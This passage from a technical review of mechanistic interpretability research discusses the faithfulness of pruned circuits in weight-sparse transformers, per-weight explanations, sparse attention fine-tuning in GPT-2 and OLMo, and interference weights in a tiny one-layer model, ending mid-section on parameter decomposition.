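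A commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well on their own. Researchers testing that hypothesis still train the subnetwork after finding it, whereas in the experiments Drori cites, choosing which parts to keep was enough without this training.

Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one. The same comparison could serve as a control for other tasks, since a circuit is better evidence of a learned mechanism if it is much smaller than the circuit for a made-up rule on the same prompts.

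### Mechanisms that appear only after pruning

In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still works because its value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens.

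Suppose the prompt has eight tokens and the value node has an activation of 1 on the name. Uniform attention delivers 1/8 of that to the last token, while a head that puts 90% of its attention on the name delivers 0.9. Someone reading a circuit with uniform attention would conclude that the model averages over the whole prompt and miss the step in which it finds the name. Mean ablation wouldn't necessarily prevent this mistake, because fixing every key at the same average also makes the attention scores equal.

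Drori also found nodes whose activations mean something different before and after pruning:

- One node in a two-name circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model. In the full model, it is positive on male names.
- Another node in a two-name circuit shows the gender of the first name at the last token and suppresses "him" when that name is female. In the full model, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name.
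- A node in a question circuit separates questions from statements. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict which of the two it was.

The discrepancy is least serious for the node that handles male and female names. It is more active on male names than on female ones in both the pruned and the full model, so pruning may only have shifted its activation on names by a constant. The other two nodes cannot play the same role in the full model as they do in the circuit, so anyone who labeled them from their activations in the pruned model would describe them wrongly. Checking the same nodes in the full model takes little effort and would catch such errors.

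### Two rules that fit the same prompts

For the two-name task, Drori pruned using prompts in which one name was always male and the other female. On these prompts, two rules give the right answer: use the pronoun for the first name, or the opposite of the pronoun for the second name. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

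Drori tested this on the sparse model with 3,072 residual channels. The full model, when choosing between "him" and "her", gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the two names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it must mainly follow the first name. He then pruned the model 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, which means they had picked up the rule about the second name.

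The full model's drop from 89% to 81% is consistent with the second name having a small influence. If it does, some of the bad circuits may be real parts of the model that pruning kept instead of the main mechanism. They would still be poor explanations, because they predict the wrong answer where the model usually gives the right one.

Adding prompts with two names of the same gender would fix this failure, but only because Drori already knew which two rules to tell apart. Repeating the pruning is a more general safeguard. Runs that differed only in their random choices produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new prompts, so a single run is weak evidence for any mechanism.

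### Layer normalisation can amplify a weak signal

Normalisation can also make a pruned circuit seem to account for more of the model's computation than it does. Before a transformer computes its scores for the next token, it divides the final residual vector by a measure of the vector's size. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the normalisation divides by 10, so the output receives 0.5. A circuit with only one of those nodes adds 0.5 before normalisation. If removing everything else shrinks the vector so much that the normalisation now divides by 1, the output still receives 0.5, and the one node appears to contribute as much as all ten did together.

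Drori found that the final residual vector was smaller in pruned models. To block the resulting amplification, he ran the full model on each batch, saved the numbers its normalisation steps divided by, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger, so amplification partly explains why the original circuits were so small.

Freezing the normalisation had a mixed effect on faithfulness. On the two-name task, it made circuits from the 3,072-channel model work better on names of the same gender, but made those from the 1,024-channel model work worse. Drori found this surprising. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. He still thinks freezing is the right thing to do, but it doesn't solve the problem alone.

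Zero ablation probably makes the amplification worse than mean ablation does. Fixing thousands of nodes at their averages leaves a constant background in the residual stream, which should keep the vector from shrinking as much. Gao and colleagues' circuits may therefore depend less on the amplification, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### The case for mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test from 2022. Under this test, activations that are claimed to mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and a node outside the circuit must be free to take any value it has on ordinary text, not only its average. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the second requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation.

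They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm a model's performance much more often than they help. This is plausible for nodes picked at random. But pruning chooses which nodes to remove by how well the remaining circuit performs, so it selects for the rare combinations that help. The nonsense circuit shows that such a search can find these combinations, at least with zero ablation.

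The other check, removing the circuit from the full model, would not detect a node whose role changes in the pruned circuit. A head that normally finds the name would pass even if it averaged over the prompt once the rest of the model was pruned.

Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes of the full model, than for the 16-fold difference in circuit size, which is based mostly on circuits they did not examine by hand.

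Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. He proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. He tried one measure, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that the circuit contains, with a node's importance defined as the rise in task loss when it is removed. All the circuits he looked at scored poorly. However, he doesn't trust the measure, because many of the missing nodes were active nearly everywhere and seemed only to keep later activations in their usual range.

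### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple pieces, reported similar problems there and suggested a remedy. Removing many nodes at once can hide the importance of some of them, because their effects cancel. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the score for "her", while two nodes outside it add 4 and −4. Removing both nodes leaves the total at 1, so they look irrelevant. Removing only the node that adds 4 changes the total to −3, and the model no longer outputs "her".

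The commenter proposed to remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. For a circuit $C$, the adversarial version could be written as

$$\min_C \Big[\, c\,|C| + \max_{m}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(C, m) \Big], \qquad x_i \rightarrow m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar x_i \quad \text{for } i \notin C ,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of nodes in the circuit, $c$ is the cost per node, and each $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary pruning sets every $m_i$ outside the circuit to 0. The adversary instead adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the task loss as high as possible, so a circuit passes only if it works regardless of what the other nodes do. The commenter thinks this also makes it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation. The adversary needs some limits, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random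 noise on individual inputs. The commenter's team makes it use one choice for a whole batch.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of an ordinary four-layer language model into about 10,000 active pieces and pruned these for the prompt "The princess lost her crown." The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With ordinary pruning, six pieces were enough to raise it to 0.895. But when those six were kept and an adversary could switch the others on or off, fully or partly, the probability fell below 0.0005. Pruning against the adversary kept 150 pieces instead of six.

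Random subsets did not solve the problem in this case. The six-piece circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.969 when the other pieces were switched on at random. Pruning with random subsets produced a 14-piece circuit, but its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket, and Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pieces that layer 1's attention uses to write to the last token. In the full model, the probability of the correct bracket dropped from 0.547 to 0.015. In a pruned circuit with everything else switched off, the same removal left it at about 1, so someone who tested only the circuit would have concluded that these pieces don't matter. When the adversary controlled the other pieces, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

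It isn't clear how strong the adversary should be. It could push the whole decomposed model's predictions to a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's with 20 optimisation steps, and to 25 with 160 steps, at which point even the complete set of pieces failed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, so the size of a "faithful" circuit depends partly on how strong an adversary researchers choose. The experiment also used an ordinary dense model, so it doesn't show how much the circuits in weight-sparse models would grow.

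### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study weight-sparse models without pruning them for a task. To find the text on which a nonzero MLP weight matters, they set only that weight to zero and record how much each next-token prediction changes. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes 100 candidate explanations, each a short Python function that marks the tokens where the weight should matter.

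To score an explanation $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except at the tokens that $f$ marks, and then everywhere except at the tokens it doesn't mark:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0} .$$

$\text{CE}_0$ is the prediction loss of the intact model, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ are the losses with the weight present only at marked or only at unmarked tokens. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight restored only at marked tokens and 2.009 with it restored only at unmarked tokens, recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. An explanation passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most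 0.25, and the function marks no more than half of all tokens.

In the published examples, recovery and inverse add up to about 1, so an explanation that passes one check usually passes the other. A function that marks every token would pass both, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, and only the limit on marked tokens rules it out. In practice, an explanation passes if it marks at most half of the text and at least three quarters of the weight's effect occurs in the marked part.

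Picking the best of 100 candidates could favour explanations that fit one text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the selected explanations on new text. Their strictest measure uses ten further samples and requires the average score to be reliably high. They compared Gao and colleagues' published model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70m.

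| Share of nonzero weights that pass | Same text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair of models gives the cleanest comparison, because both were trained on the same stories. On one new text, the sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's. On ten new texts, it is more than six times as high, because many explanations of dense weights had passed on the single text by chance. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version listed for ICML 2026, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These figures match the column for one new text.

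The order of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Using a different language model to write the explanations changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order. Weights in sparse models tend to have larger effects, which are easier to measure and explain, but this can't account for the whole gap because sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

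Some of the explanations are simple. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters on the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Explaining a weight in the string-closing circuit takes more context. The best explanation based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

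This method avoids the main problems that Drori found. It removes one weight from an otherwise intact model, so it cannot create a new mechanism by removing a convenient set of nodes, and normalisation has little to amplify. Its evidence for weight-sparse training therefore doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method. But it can miss redundant weights, because removing only one of them changes little.

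An explanation that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their pass rates a lower bound, since short Python functions can't easily express meanings such as "this phrase refers to a person". They did not test whether explanations of single weights can be combined into a circuit that predicts what the full model does.

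## Sparsifying attention in trained language models

Jacobian SAEs sparsify computation only in MLPs, so they leave the connections that attention makes between tokens as dense as before. Attention also has far more connections than an MLP, because a latent at one token can depend on latents at every earlier token.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025, later retitled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*) presents a way to fine-tune an existing model until it uses less than 1% of its connections between tokens. The fine-tuned models predict text almost as well as before and have much smaller circuits, but they may not work the same way as the originals.

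### Edges and gates

In symbols, the attention step described for the string-closing circuit is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $q_i$ is the query of the current token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of a token it can read, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. An edge is one token reading from another through one head, which happens whenever $\alpha_{ij}$ isn't zero. The softmax never produces an exact zero, so in an ordinary model every possible edge exists. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each has 2,080 edges on a 64-token text, which makes about 300,000 in total.

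An L1 penalty can't reduce this number, because a token's attention weights always add up to 1. The researchers instead give each edge a gate $A_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the dot product into the probability that the gate is open. A dot product of 5 gives 99.3%, and −5 gives 0.7%. The gates reuse the model's own queries and keys, so the method adds no parameters and can start from the pretrained weights. Some gates start closed, which harms the model's predictions, but the model recovers after a small number of training steps.

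The penalty is the expected number of open gates, $\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, which is an L0 penalty in expectation. It changes smoothly even though the actual number of open gates jumps. The prediction loss depends on gates that are fully open or closed, so the researchers use the Gumbel-softmax trick to get a gradient for it. The trick adds random noise to each gate's score and then uses the slope of an S-shaped curve in place of the slope of the gate's jump, as with the node switches used to prune weight-sparse models.

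A TopK rule for attention would make every head attend to the same number of tokens. Gates let this number vary between heads and between tokens, and it can be zero. Heads in ordinary GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token of the text, a common pattern for heads that have nothing useful to attend to. In the gated model, this attention falls to about zero from layer 5 onward, presumably because a head can close all its gates instead.

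A token whose gate is closed can still influence the head's output, because it counts in the denominator of the softmax. Suppose $d = 64$, one open token has a dot product of 16, and 50 closed tokens have dot products of −8. After division by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, the open token contributes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ to the denominator and the closed ones contribute $50\,e^{-1} \approx 18.4$. The open token therefore gets a weight of 0.29, instead of the 1 it would get if the closed tokens were left out of the softmax. The closed tokens send no values, but they lower the open token's weight, and a count of open edges doesn't include this effect.

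### A limit on the loss instead of a fixed penalty

The simplest way to train such a model would be to add the number of edges, multiplied by some fixed weight, to the prediction loss. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, used the same kind of gates in an earlier model and found that the result was sensitive to this weight. If it was too high, the model ended up with no connections at all. They therefore set a limit $\tau$ on the loss and removed as many edges as the limit allowed. The language-model version does the same:

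$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and CE (cross-entropy) is the next-token prediction loss. Training turns this into

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\,\min_\theta \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau)\Big],$$

and alternates between updating the parameters and updating $\lambda$. With a limit of 3.50, a loss of 3.45 makes $\lambda$ fall, so the pressure to close gates becomes relatively stronger. A loss of 3.60 makes $\lambda$ rise, and accuracy takes priority again. No single weight is likely to suit the whole run, since the first edges to go cost little and later ones cost more. When the loss of one model suddenly jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure eased automatically until the model had recovered.

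SPARTAN itself is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Each object is a token, and an edge should mean that one object affects what another does next. The true causes are known in a simulated scene, so researchers can check the edges against them. On a version of the game Pong, SPARTAN's graph differed from the true one by 1.5 edges on average. An ordinary transformer's graph differed by 6.4, even though Lei and colleagues chose the threshold on its attention weights that gave the best match. In a physics simulation, the differences were 1.2 and 6.3 edges, respectively. SPARTAN's predictions were also slightly better on both. This is good evidence that the penalty can find real dependencies, at least where each token is a separate object. A similar test isn't possible for language because there is no true graph to compare against.

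SPARTAN and the language-model version count connections differently. Suppose token 1 sends information to token 2 in one layer, and token 2 sends it on to token 3 in the next. SPARTAN counts all the paths by multiplying the layers' gate matrices, $(A^2 + I)(A^1 + I)$, where $I$ accounts for what stays at each token. It penalizes three connections between different tokens, including the indirect one from 1 to 3. The language-model version adds up the edges in each layer and penalizes only two. It therefore discourages indirect routes less, and a reader of the circuit would have to trace these routes through intermediate tokens.

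### How many edges remain

The researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2 small's weights on web text. For OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. For both models, they penalised differences between the new model's predictions and the original's. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 chip, which makes the method far more practical for existing models than weight-sparse training. The method doesn't make the models faster to run, because they still have to compute every dot product to determine which gates open.

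A preliminary test used Llama 3.2 1B with much longer texts. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens a head attends to at each position, assuming the percentages refer to all the edges a head could have.

| | Text length (tokens) | Loss before | Loss after | Edges left | Tokens read per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 1.1 |
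| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | not given | close to dense model | about 0.4% | 16 |

These similar percentages describe very different models. A typical head in GPT-2 reads something at only one position in 14, while a head in Llama reads 16 tokens at every position. The percentage depends on text length, so a head that read exactly one token at every position would keep 3.1% of its edges on texts of 64 tokens and 0.02% on texts of 8,192. The number of tokens a head reads per position is therefore a better guide to how readable the attention is.

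The researchers set the loss limits slightly above the original pretraining loss, and the losses rose by 0.02 and 0.05, although the paper's abstract says that the method can retain the original loss. With these increases, the models give the correct next token about 2% and 5% less probability on average. Sparsification could have raised the losses by more than this, because the ordinary GPT-2 and OLMo did not get the same additional training. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's.

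The Llama test is fairer in this respect because the researchers fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version on the same five billion tokens. On two tasks that involved finding a piece of information hidden in a long text, the sparse model's accuracy was 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense model. But finding one hidden item suits sparse attention. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse models averages over all tokens, so it uses few weights but as many edges as possible. The researchers acknowledge that tasks requiring very dense attention still need testing.

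### Smaller circuits

To find circuits, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and the same sentence with 1301. They replaced one head or edge at a time with its activation from the other prompt and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept the highest-ranked heads or edges, froze the rest at zero or at an average, and counted how many they needed to recover 90% of the preference.

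On tasks such as this one and identifying which of two people receives a gift, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a simpler task, continuing a repeated string of letters, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Most of the 9 heads clearly read from a fixed distance back, as heads that copy repeated text are known to do.

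Circuits should have fewer edges when the model has so few left, so the number of heads is more informative. Even that comparison may exaggerate the difference, because ranking components one at a time works poorly when several do the same job. Learned pruning gave Gao and colleagues far smaller circuits than ranking did, and if dense models have more of this duplication, a better search could shrink their circuits more than those of sparse models. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that small circuits can be misleading, and that concern applies here too. Testing the circuits on new inputs, as was done for the bracket circuit, would help to address it.

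### What an edge carries

An attention edge shows which token a head read, but not which feature it copied. Let $d_f$ be the decoder vector of a latent $f$ at token $j$, $z_f$ its activation, and $e_g$ the encoder vector of a later latent $g$ at token $i$. Leaving out normalisation, the direct contribution of $f$ to $g$ through one head is

$$z_f \; A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\; \big(e_g^{T}\, W_O W_V\, d_f\big) ,$$

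where $W_V$ produces the head's values and $W_O$ writes its output to the residual stream. Closing a gate sets this to zero for every pair of latents at the two tokens. If the gate is open, the term in brackets can be nonzero for all of them. With 20 active latents at each token, one edge can carry 400 connections between features, and the penalty does nothing to reduce that number. The circuits in weight-sparse models are more specific because they name single channels within a head.

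The researchers identified the features in GPT-2 with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of transcoders whose latents each read from one MLP's input but can contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. They trained one on the original model and one on the sparse model, and computed how strongly earlier latents affect later ones with all nonlinear steps held fixed. To measure how much of an effect passes through a given attention head, they recomputed the effect without the paths through that head.

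Across ten prompts, 90% of the effect between two latents passed through 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and through 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads. The analysis took minutes per prompt instead of hours because it could skip edges with closed gates.

The most detailed example uses the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*. In the sparse model, five edges from the token "large" to the last token carry 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small". In the original model, the same share is spread over more than forty heads. The researchers found that the heads read the token "large" because features for "large" and "opposite" shape its key, while features for quoted text at the last token shape the query. They conclude that the heads carry the "large" features to the end of the prompt and turn them into "small".

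This account does describe what the edges carry, but that information comes from the transcoder. After pruning, the graph still contained 82 latents, and the researchers grouped most of them into four clusters, including "large" and "opposite". Sparse attention reduced the number of routes between the clusters, but the connections between individual latents were still not sparse. The researchers suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights or with methods that limit superposition.

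### A reorganised model

The sparse model's circuits also differ from the original's. On two tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many heads were compared. Two random sets of 10 heads out of 144 would overlap by 7% on average, but two sets of 60 would overlap by 42%. The researchers also compared each sparse head's edges with an equal number of the original head's strongest edges. Only 5 to 10% matched, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads.

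The researchers aim to reorganise the model's computation into a simpler form, and they expect the circuits to change. They also conclude that much of the original attention is redundant. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which shares an author with the paper, similarly suggests that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. But the low overlap weakens the paper's conclusion. If the missing edges had been redundant, removing them should have left the important ones in place. The low overlap suggests instead that the model learned other ways to do the same tasks. This shows that sparse attention is sufficient, but not that the original model ignored most of its edges.

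This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to explain the original GPT-2. It matters less if the sparse model can replace the original, because an explanation then only has to be true of the sparse model. The small rise in loss makes replacement seem possible, but benchmark averages could hide changes in rare behaviour, which may be what a safety researcher most wants to examine.

Training with sparse attention from the start would avoid the question of what fine-tuning changed. The researchers did this only in a small model with four layers and one head per layer, which learned to add two-digit numbers. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits needed for its sum, and in the second it attended to the carry only when there was one. A model trained without the sparsity penalty also added correctly, but spread the information over nearly all tokens. The researchers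 leave open whether a language model trained with sparse attention from the start would have simpler circuits than a fine-tuned one.

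## Finding sparse connections in the weights of trained models

Fine-tuning a model to use sparse attention changes the circuits that researchers want to explain. Researchers can avoid this by working out which of the trained model's existing connections matter, without changing its weights. If most connections are irrelevant, a description that omits them would be sparse and still apply to the original model.

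In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic wrote out the direct connections in a one-layer transformer and measured how much each one affects the model's predictions. Most of the connections were dispensable, but tens of millions remained.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

The model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has no normalisation, so the direct effect of one unit on another is a fixed product of weight matrices.

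Turner and colleagues needed interpretable units. They used tokens and positions at the input, logits (the scores that the softmax turns into next-token probabilities) at the output, and the 4,096 latents of a transcoder in place of the MLP's neurons. They then computed the virtual weights along each path. For example, the direct weight from an input token to a next token is the dot product of the vector that the input token adds to the residual stream and the vector that reads off the next token's logit.

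There are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, so the input has 5,120 units. The virtual weights fall into six families:

| Connection | Possible pairs | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to latents | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Latents to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logits through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
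| Input to latents through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Total | | 331.4 million |

The model built from these weights gives the same outputs as the original transformer because the researchers add back the transcoder's error as a correction. They don't score the correction, so the analysis leaves out whatever the transcoder misses.

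All 331 million virtual weights come from 2.9 million parameters, so training can't set them independently. For example, the token "IN" has 4,096 direct weights to possible next tokens, all of which are dot products with the same 256 numbers. Changing those numbers to make one next token more likely also changes the weights to many other tokens. Some of the resulting weights are useful, and the rest are interference.

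### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the prediction. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". No path ranks "E" first, but "E" is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three.

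The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would start with a connection that can only make the predictions worse.

To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues use two measures. A weight's effectiveness is its expected effect on the model's output probabilities. Let $a$ be the vector of the weight's contributions to all the logits on one input, and $p$ the model's probabilities. Then

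$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[a^T F a\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^T .$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The formula estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. It uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

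For a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit $j$ from a source with activation $s$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

Suppose "IN" has a weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 1 to another with a probability of 0.2. When "IN" occurs, the first weight contributes about ½ × 2² × 0.0001 = 0.0002, and the second contributes about ½ × 1² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. The smaller weight has 400 times the effect because the larger one promotes a token that the other paths have made very improbable.

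Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight makes the predictions better or worse. For this, the researchers use helpfulness, the average rise in the prediction loss when they remove the weight. For a weight that leads to a single logit, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j = t}\Big],$$

where $t$ is the token that comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $s = w = 1$ and $p_j = 0.2$, the logarithm is −0.135. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss by 0.135 whenever the next token isn't $j$, and raises it by 0.865 when it is. The weight is helpful if $j$ comes next more than 13.5% of the time. For "utions" after "IN" that share is zero, so the weight is always harmful.

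If the model's probabilities were exactly right in every context, this average would equal the KL divergence estimated by effectiveness. A KL divergence can't be negative, so a weight can be harmful only where the model's probabilities are wrong.

Effectiveness takes little enough compute that the researchers measured it for all 331 million weights, over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that lead to latents or attention scores. A single weight also usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to determine even the sign of its average helpfulness. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

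### Large weights, effective weights and helpful weights

The size of a weight from "IN" is a poor guide to how helpful it is. The typical weight is about a third as large as the largest, but effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations that make sense after "IN".

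The largest weights are sometimes the helpful ones. For example, one latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully promote punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. Another latent responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but still leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

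A third latent is active on line breaks inside repeated declarations in program code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Someone looking only at the raw weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the latent detects where a token is. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace tokens. Attention indicates that the text is code, on line breaks and other whitespace alike, and the negative weights keep the latent off on everything except line breaks.

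In all six families, the large majority of the most effective weights are helpful, and the most helpful weight has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one in its family. In the middle range of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights are mixed, and effectiveness can't separate them. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total help from the others.

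This is good evidence that interference weights exist in a trained transformer, especially because the "utions" weight connects two tokens and doesn't depend on any learned dictionary. It is less clear how many of the harmful weights result from a lack of space. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, so longer training might have removed some of them. Training the same model for longer, or with a wider residual stream, would show which ones persist.

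### Too many connections remain

The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, least effective first, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Number | Multiple of the original parameters | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.07 |

The text rounds the last figure up to 0.1. These increases in loss are small compared with the 4.9 nats by which the whole model improves on random guessing. Removing weights by size instead increased the loss much more. But with 1% of the virtual weights left, about as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions were much worse.

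A better score for ranking the weights probably wouldn't change this much. In the random sample, 48% of the weights had a positive average helpfulness, so a rule that never removes a helpful weight would leave over 150 million. A looser rule, which keeps only enough weights to account for 90% of the total helpfulness, might do better. The researchers estimate that this would take 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million, which is nearly three times the original parameter count. However, the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect. The researchers haven't built the model that this rule would produce.

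Turner and colleagues think the problem is the choice of units. Suppose 1,000 tokens end a word and each raises the logits of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting them directly takes a million virtual weights, nearly all of them helpful, so no pruning rule could safely remove them. One unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" would reduce this to 2,001 connections: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the two, and 1,000 out of the second. The researchers suggest looking for units that represent similar categories, such as languages or parts of speech. They also note that some of their transcoder latents respond to several unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too.

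The problem also appears in larger models. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many virtual weights between the latents of a cross-layer transcoder connect latents that are never active together, even over millions of tokens. They reduced the effect of these weights by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two latents are active together. They also traced circuits one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid interference weights. This works for a single prompt but doesn't give a description that holds for all inputs. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* instead masks most virtual weights while training the transcoder.

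### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in a network's weights. It splits the weights into a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

A toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions shows what the components should look like. The network computes

$$\hat x = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b),$$

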